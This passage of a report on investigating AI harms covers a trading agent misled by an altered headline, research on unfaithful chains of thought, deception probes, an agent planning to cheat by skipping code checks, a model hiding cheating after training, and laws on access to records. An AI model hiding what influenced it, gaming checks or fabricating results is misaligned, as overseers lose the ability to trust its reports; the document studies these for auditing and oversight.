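Ren and colleagues use a fictional trade to show how the records fit together. On Day 1, an AI trading agent receives an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA, "NVDA upgraded". The agent stores a positive outlook for the company. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss prompts the firm to investigate.

They list ten signals that a firm should record. The table starts with those that existing studies record most often and ends with the rarest:

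| Signal | Question it helps to answer about the trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | What reason did the agent give, and how sure did it claim to be? |
| Time-stamped inputs | When did the headline arrive, and from where? |
| Model version and configuration | Which model and instructions produced each order? |
| Messages between agents | Did one agent pass the belief to another? |
| Evaluation over time | How often had equally confident predictions been right? |
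| State and memory | When did the belief enter the agent's memory, and which orders used it? |
| Order linked to intent | What belief and permission lay behind each order? |
| Human intervention | Who approved the Day 5 order? |
| External records | How many shares did the firm really own? |
| Identical-input replay | Does the agent make the same decision again? |

The investigators can then compare the agent's account with records that the agent can't change:

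| | Agent's account | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| News | NVIDIA has been upgraded | The original news feed contains no such headline |
| Reason for buying | "Upgrade signals upside" | The order relied on a belief stored on Day 1, which came from the altered headline |
| Confidence | 90% | Past predictions made with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
| Shares owned | 3,000 | 2,800, because the broker filled only 800 of the 1,000 ordered on Day 5 |

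The agent's stated reason for buying may be faithful, since the supposed upgrade did lead to the order. But it does not justify the order, because there was no upgrade. An investigator has to check both whether the stated reason produced the action and whether it was true.

The records also show that the Day 5 order passed a check against a limit of 3,000 shares and that the head of the trading desk approved it. So the order was authorised, but the investigators can't tell from this whether the desk head knew that it depended on an unverified headline. They would need to know what was on the screen when the desk head approved it, as they did for the nurse in the hospital case.

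The memory record connects the headline to the orders, so investigators can trace the loss back to the two purchases, then the belief, then the headline. They can also look for every other decision that used the belief. In this example, a bond trade on Day 4 did not use it, so they can leave that trade alone. The firm should then delete the belief and correct its share count.

A rerun can test whether the headline led to the Day 5 order, but the investigators must remove both the headline and the false information stored in the agent's memory. If they remove only the headline, it would seem to make no difference, because the agent would still have that information. Even a clear result would explain only why the firm owned the shares. Their price may have fallen on Day 9 for an unrelated reason.

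A firm that investigates only after losses will miss many such errors. Ren and colleagues describe one set of simulated attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero.

### What nobody records yet

Ren and colleagues reviewed research on trading agents and found that no study recorded more than three of the five things needed to reconstruct a single decision. The five are time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention.

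The classifications are provisional because one person made them, often from summaries instead of full papers. They also describe research projects, so a trading firm's private systems may keep better records. But firms have little official guidance. The US banking guidance excludes AI agents, and none of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues examined prescribes a format for agents' records.

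One design creates part of the record automatically. The agent can only propose a trade. Ordinary software checks the agent's identity, limits and approvals and, if they pass, issues a one-time code for that exact trade. In a test, this system blocked all 36 unauthorised actions and allowed all 8 legitimate ones. An agent given the rules only in its instructions accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions. The code proves that a trade had permission, but investigators would still need other records to learn why the agent proposed it.

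### How faithful a chain of thought is

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They produce this text in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out what determined the answer even if it looks like a transcript of the model's calculation.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was C. If a model switched to C when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned this. The six types of hint included answers hidden in the question's metadata and information the model was not supposed to have.

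*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that a chain of thought is faithful.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases.

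The best result is encouraging, but an investigator shouldn't treat it as the probability that a particular explanation is complete. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate can also depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

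Investigators also need the chain of thought, because the final answer reveals much less. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. An organisation that stores only what the user saw will lose most of this evidence.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents get much of their information from emails, web pages and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes their reasoning less informative in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, for opinions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The models also received clues to the user's own views, either in the user's message or as the same text returned by a tool.

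All 15 models were less likely to state that they were adapting their answer to the user when the clue about the user's views came from a tool. Answers that followed the user's views without disclosing it were 3 to 21 percentage points more common, depending on the model. Models also disclosed the adaptation less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when they received a summary.

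The experiment was about opinions, not fraud or sabotage, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance. But it suggests that investigators should be especially careful when an agent may have acted on something it read, because its chain of thought might not mention the document that influenced it most.

Asking models to name their sources did not reliably solve the problem. With that instruction, the gap between user messages and tool results narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because they disclosed less about what was in the user's message.

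Gema and colleagues also had another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed the user's views. Given one such answer and one that did not follow them, it would rank the pair correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought improved this by only one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

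### Reasoning that does not match the result

A chain of thought can also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in their written reasoning, such as miscalculating a side of a triangle, and still give the right answer. Following the written steps would produce a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

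*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. An investigator should therefore look for the point where the conclusion stops following from the argument. The measured rate of mismatches between reasoning and decision differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers identified the decision by a crude search for the last relevant phrase or had agents mark it explicitly. Developers can make later audits easier by requiring agents to mark their decisions explicitly.

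Investigators also have to compare the model's reasoning with the original instruction. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet sometimes assessed whether the material was safe instead of doing the task it had been given. Its reasoning looked responsible, and only someone who had the instruction could see that the model had switched tasks.

### A lead, not a confession

A chain of thought is still worth keeping. During a test, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Investigators could then look for the skipped checks in the log, which they might never have thought to do otherwise.

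Investigators can therefore learn more from what a chain of thought includes than from what it omits. If it mentions a suspicious email, they can find the email and test its effect, but an email it doesn't mention may also have influenced the model. Even a stated reason needs checking, because it may have had no effect on what the model did.

The investigator should also ask how the developer trained the model. Researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought could teach it to hide the cheating rather than stop. After such training, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat.

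An auditor can test a stated reason in two ways by rerunning the model. One is to alter the chain of thought, for example by removing a step or inserting an error, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that step. The other is to alter the instructions or documents the model received, which can also reveal reasons the chain of thought never mentions.

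### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the second approach in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

Researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a small program that generates random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the program returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model's answer was 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and "max" was misleading because the program can return a number higher than that input. With those names, the model made an error in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made an error in only 1 of 30.

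Another model invented a file name for a tool call because an instruction to reply in a fixed format with "NO other text" left it no room to report that the file was missing. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model reported the problem. An after-harm audit that found this could recommend the simple fix of letting agents report problems.

A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the AI that runs it, so cost is no reason to accept an agent's explanation without testing it. The investigator must be able to rerun the model but doesn't need its weights. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the written explanations their system produces may be partly wrong or incomplete, and they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. An investigator should also rely only on those effects, and should test several edits because one edit may change more than intended.

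### Finding the step that went wrong

When an AI agent's long run fails, investigators want to know which step to examine. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. Researchers mark this step in the transcripts of failed runs and test whether an AI can find it.

Ren and colleagues report that on a set of such runs called Who&When, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Finding the agent is easier because one agent may act many times. If an agent made its decisive mistake at step 4, a method that picks the same agent's action at step 12 has found the right agent but the wrong step. A firm may then know which agent to suspend without knowing what to repair.

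The runs in this type of test come from older systems. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 failures by agents built on GPT-4o. It also describes a newer method, AgenTracer, whose developers trained a model on about 2,500 failed runs to find the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) followed how errors spread from step to step. On Who&When, its method found the decisive step more often than the methods it was compared with, but all of them were still much worse at finding the step than at finding the responsible agent. The error-propagation method also became less accurate at finding the agent on some of the longer runs.

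Explaining a failure is difficult partly because it may not have a single decisive step. In the share trade, the agent accepted an altered headline, stored it as a belief and bought shares without checking it again. The desk head then approved an order based on it. Correcting any one of these steps might have prevented the Day 5 purchase. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several failing steps and asks the AI to explain each one and propose a better action. This suits an audit well because the firm may need to fix more than one step.

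*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also counts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one. A near miss is often good enough for an investigator, who can read the surrounding steps. In a 200-step run, even a rough location could save hours.

An investigator can test whether a step contributed to the failure by correcting it and rerunning the agent from that point several times. If the failure usually disappears, the step mattered. For example, the trading firm could restore the agent's state just before the Day 5 order, delete the false belief and see whether the agent still buys.

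Ren and colleagues propose using an AI to help with such reviews. It should use a different family of models from the agent under investigation, cite a record for every finding, and be unable to change the records. A person would then check the cited records and sign off. That check is essential because automated methods often pick the wrong step.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator with white-box access can also study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer.

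**Probing** uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for a pattern in the activations. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to new ones. In 2025, Apollo Research tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations that included concealing insider trading. A probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers when its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still did not consider this a robust defence.

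A probe can also detect something real without establishing that it did harm. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival manipulated AI pricing agents by changing how market data was presented, but not the numbers. Probes could identify the manipulated runs but could not determine whether the resulting prices were harmful. In an audit, a positive result would be a reason to examine the inputs more closely.

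Newer tools describe a model's activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of them helped an AI predict if a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide something.

The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's explanations included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Altering the activations might have worked better, but the experiment did not allow the AI to do this. For ordinary failures, though, an investigator who can rerun the model should start by changing the prompt.

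**Tracing the internal steps** goes further by following how parts of the model combine to produce one output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation.

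The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also required a simplified substitute for parts of the model, which can miss some of what the original does. An agent's run may include hundreds of pages of text, so an investigator would probably have to find the important step some other way before using this method to trace it.

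**Tracing behaviour to training** requires the training data or detailed records of how the developer changed the model. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much access matters by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not.

Even with full access, a developer may remain unsure why a model behaved as it did. In a real incident the same year, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then looked for the cause among its training changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

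OpenAI could have got a firmer answer by training versions of the model with different combinations of the changes. Three changes would require eight versions, including one with none of them and one with all three. This test would be expensive for a large model, and nobody could design it without a record of each change.

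## Who can obtain the records and demand an explanation

An auditor cannot examine records that their holder refuses to hand over or says do not exist. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the car recorded what its software had detected and sent the record to Tesla the same night. The victims' lawyers got it only five and a half years later, when an expert they hired recovered a copy from the car.

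### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at roughly 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

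After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a file of its Autopilot data, called a snapshot. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video showing what the software detected and what commands it gave the car. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that McGee's car sent its snapshot immediately and received an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

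About two months later, David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding contradictory evidence, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the victims said that switching on the computer could have started automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk.

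The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. From May 2023, their lawyers asked for the crash data and the video. Tesla searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip. It found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024, a judge told Tesla to hand over any further logs and video, and in May Tesla said it had nothing more.

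The lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol that August. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. A hacker known as greentheonly, whom the lawyers had brought in, objected that he would recommend this to someone who wanted to destroy evidence. In October, he examined a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019.

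The video made from this data shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both sides could accept what the software had detected and still disagree about who was at fault. Tesla argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the victims' lawyers argued that it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending.

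### Whether Tesla deleted the data

The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the victims' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. Tesla also accepts that the snapshot was on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's account.

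In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. The victims had asked her to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused, partly because they had received everything three months before the trial, but ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and testing the data.

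The ruling is reasonable on the evidence she describes, but Tesla's penalty was small partly because the victims had found the data themselves. If the Highway Patrol had scrapped the car's computers, the victims would have had no snapshot and little chance of proving that Tesla had one.

A state judge in a different case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, though Electrek attributes the sanction to the trial judge. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla insisted in the state case that it had already produced certain records, then handed over 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025.

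### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* (2025) reports a dispute over whether an earlier deal between the parties reduces that total to $172 million.

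The victims were bystanders, which helped their claim. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing in most states.

Nobody can say how much of the $200 million reflects the missing data. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled the company's handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages but let the victims' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of the victims' experts told the press that she thought the jury had meant to punish a cover-up, but the verdict includes no finding of one.

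In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

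### Who can ask for what

The victims in Florida relied on the general rules of American lawsuits, under which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Other laws give particular people a right to records or explanations:

| Who asks | Whom they ask | What they can get | What may follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority, under the EU AI Act | Provider | Incident report, documents, sometimes source code | Enforcement action; fines for misleading answers |
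| Person affected by a decision, under the AI Act | Deployer | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to an authority; penalties set by national law |
| Person affected by an automated decision, under EU data protection law | Organisation that made the decision or calculated the score | The procedure actually applied to their data | Complaint or lawsuit; fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
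| Refused borrower in the United States | Lender | The principal reasons | Compensation, and punitive damages of up to $10,000 |
| Injured person, under the EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Relevant evidence | The court presumes that the product was defective |

### What authorities can find out

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority that supervises the market in the country concerned. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits, counted from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident, are:

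- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

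That last rule addresses the same danger that arose in the dispute over switching on the Tesla computer, but it only requires the provider to notify the authority before altering the system. The authority should therefore ask for an unaltered copy of the system, its settings and its logs as soon as it is notified.

The authority can see the provider's documentation and training data. It can also demand the source code, but only if other tests have proved insufficient and it needs the code to check that the system complies with the Act. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

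The procedure depends heavily on the provider, which is the first to judge whether its own product was involved. A provider that searched its servers badly, as Tesla did, could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. Article 73 also gives victims no right to see the report.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. The draft covers indirect harm, for example when a faulty analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. It was open for comments until 7 November 2025, and providers should follow the final version once the Commission adopts one.

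In the hospital case, the vendor would probably report the patient's harm under medical device law rather than Article 73, which for medical devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The device rules set similar deadlines and restrictions on altering the product, so the authority would still hear about the harm if the vendor recognised that its software might have contributed.

### Explanations for people affected by a decision

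Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system about the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is unlikely to help many people before the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

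Article 86 covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. Emergency triage software is on the list, but the hospital's model probably counts as high-risk only as a medical device, so the family could not use Article 86. Two patients harmed by similar software in the same building could therefore have different rights, which is hard to justify.

EU data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that they could not be relied on to pay. The information Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed, including a score, pointed to very good creditworthiness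 and so could not account for the refusal.

The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

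The words "actually applied" are especially useful for audits after harm because a company cannot satisfy them with a general description of credit scoring, or with a score calculated afterwards by another method. But the person receiving the explanation can rarely check it. In this case, the contradiction was obvious because a good score does not normally lead to a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed a bad score with invented reasons, the customer could not have noticed. Since providers can manipulate explanations, an authority or court should compare the explanation with the log of the original decision.

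Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The ruling applies to decisions made solely by automated means. The hospital could argue that its nurse made the decision at 03:14, but a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens that defence. The same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. If the ward's nurses almost always accepted the scores, the family could reasonably argue that the scoring was itself an automated decision.

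### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies even if nobody suspects an error. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

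Failing to reach the required score does not count as a specific reason. The reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually considered, even if a factor's connection to creditworthiness is unclear. If the age of a car was a main reason for refusing a car loan, the lender has to say so. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

This approach reaches people who would never think to ask for an explanation, and short reasons are easy to act on. But the list does not show how much each factor mattered or what would have changed the decision. A European customer who asks may learn more about the procedure, while an American applicant is more likely to get some explanation without having to press for it. Ideally, a refused applicant would get the main reasons automatically and could demand a fuller account if those reasons looked wrong.

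In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders cannot refuse to give reasons because their algorithm is too complex to explain. It added in 2023 that choosing the nearest reason from a standard form is not enough if that reason is inaccurate or too vague. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the guidance.

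### Evidence for people who have been injured

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or a false accusation of fraud. Scoring software that a hospital bought in 2025 would remain under the older rules unless a later change was substantial enough to make it a new product.

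Under Article 9, an injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to provide that evidence in an understandable form if the cost is reasonable. This could prevent the manufacturer from answering the family with thousands of pages of raw logs.

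Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product violated a safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Another presumption applies when people have received the evidence but technical or scientific complexity still makes their case excessively difficult to prove. They need only show that a defect, or its connection with the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

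In the hospital case, the clinical notes would probably make the family's claim plausible, since they show a lactate result of 4.1 and no alert. The vendor would then have to disclose its logs, including the entry about the filled-in value. If it refused, the court would presume the software was defective. The family would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm, or show that proving this was excessively difficult and that the connection was likely.

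The directive covers manufacturers, so it would not help the family prove that the hospital had failed to check how the software handled missing tests. A separate AI Liability Directive would have let courts order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence in claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025.

Each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Some started late, including Germany, whose cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they might not be able to create its new presumptions.

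### The presumption that a computer was right

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was burdensome and seemed unnecessary for most machines, and the older presumption then applied.

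Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, led to great injustice for people who ran Post Office branches. It showed money missing from their branches, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls as real. British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data.

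To overcome the presumption, defendants needed evidence that Horizon had made errors. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and the Post Office was often also the prosecutor. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon properly and disclose its problems. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a special law in May 2024.

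The Post Office also failed to meet its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence that might help the defence. The presumption made that failure more damaging, because a court that heard nothing about bugs would assume there were none.

A general presumption that computers work properly still has some use, because demanding expert evidence about every cash register or speed camera whose record nobody disputes would be wasteful. But when someone gives a specific reason to doubt the computer, or when its record is the main evidence against them, the party relying on it should have to disclose its known faults, error reports and recent changes before the court assumes that it worked. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice began consulting on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software.

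If a court applied the English presumption to the hospital's software, it would start by assuming that the score of 0.30 was right. The family would then need to know about the filled-in value before they could get the log that records it.

### How the rules affect record-keeping

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these rules could affect a vendor's decisions. Suppose a vendor faces 100 claims of €500,000 each, and complete logs would show that it was at fault in 40 of them. If the logs are missing, claimants win only 10 cases when they must prove fault, but 80 when the missing logs count against the vendor.

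| Rule | Cost if the vendor kept the logs | Cost if the logs are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants must prove fault without help | €20 million | €5 million |
| Missing logs count against the vendor | €20 million | €40 million |

Losing the logs saves the vendor €15 million under the first rule and costs it €20 million under the second. Most vendors would not destroy evidence on purpose, but the rule may still affect how long they keep logs or how hard they search for them.

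The second rule also leads to at least 40 undeserved payments, because claimants win 80 cases but the vendor was at fault in only 40. This is easier to accept when the vendor could have avoided paying by keeping cheap records. Making the vendor pay would be unfair if the hospital controlled the logs and deleted them without the vendor's knowledge. The presumption should therefore apply to whoever had the duty and the practical ability to keep the record.

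The new directive does not fully achieve this. Article 9 covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a vendor might argue that it cannot disclose a log it deleted or never created. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by stating that a product counts as breaking safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging. But the AI Act does not specify most of what a log must contain, so a vendor could meet its logging duty and still have no record of the filled-in lactate value. Courts could close more of the gap by treating an unreasonably short retention period as a failure to disclose.

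In *Benavides*, the rules gave Tesla much less reason to search thoroughly. Bloom could not impose the most severe penalties without evidence of bad faith, which is hard to get from outside a company. A less severe rule could apply to negligence. For example, the court could presume that the missing data would have supported the victims on the point it concerned, but let the company defend itself on everything else.

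### Industry's objections

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. They can lose value if a competitor obtains their code or training data, and a competitor could sue to get it. But a court can restrict who sees the material, hold part of a hearing in private or appoint an independent expert. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to have powers to protect confidentiality. Much of what an investigator needs would also be of little use to a competitor, such as the record that the hospital's software supplied a lactate value of 1.0 at 03:12.

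If protective measures allow only the lawyers and experts to see the evidence, the family may have to accept a settlement or a judgment without knowing exactly why. Other hospitals that use the same software may not learn of the fault. Courts should therefore allow the parties to publish the finding, and any safety problem it reveals, even if the code remains confidential.

Cost is a better objection for small companies. Searching old systems, removing other people's personal data and paying experts can cost more than a minor claim is worth. The requirement that disclosure be proportionate helps limit these costs, and a company that has planned its records in advance will find them more easily. A company should not be able to refuse all disclosure because its own poor record-keeping makes the search expensive.

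Business groups also fear large and unpredictable awards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations in Tesla's appeal, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by accelerating, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The groups warn that companies may leave out a safety feature if adding it makes them liable for not adding others.

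This is a serious argument about how courts should define a defect and limit damages, but it doesn't justify withholding records. If a manufacturer believes the driver was to blame, it should want the data that shows what the driver and the car did. Tesla's own lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

Companies worry that people with weak claims will demand records in the hope of finding something. The directive's plausibility requirement should stop some of them, though courts in different countries may require different amounts of evidence. If courts require too much, claimants will need the records themselves to meet the requirement for access.

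Courts can reduce this problem by ordering disclosure in stages. In the hospital case, a judge could first order the vendor to disclose the log entries for one patient on one night. If the entries showed a measured lactate value and a correct score, the vendor could keep its model private. If the lactate value had been filled in rather than measured, the judge could order the vendor to rerun the score with the laboratory's result of 4.1.
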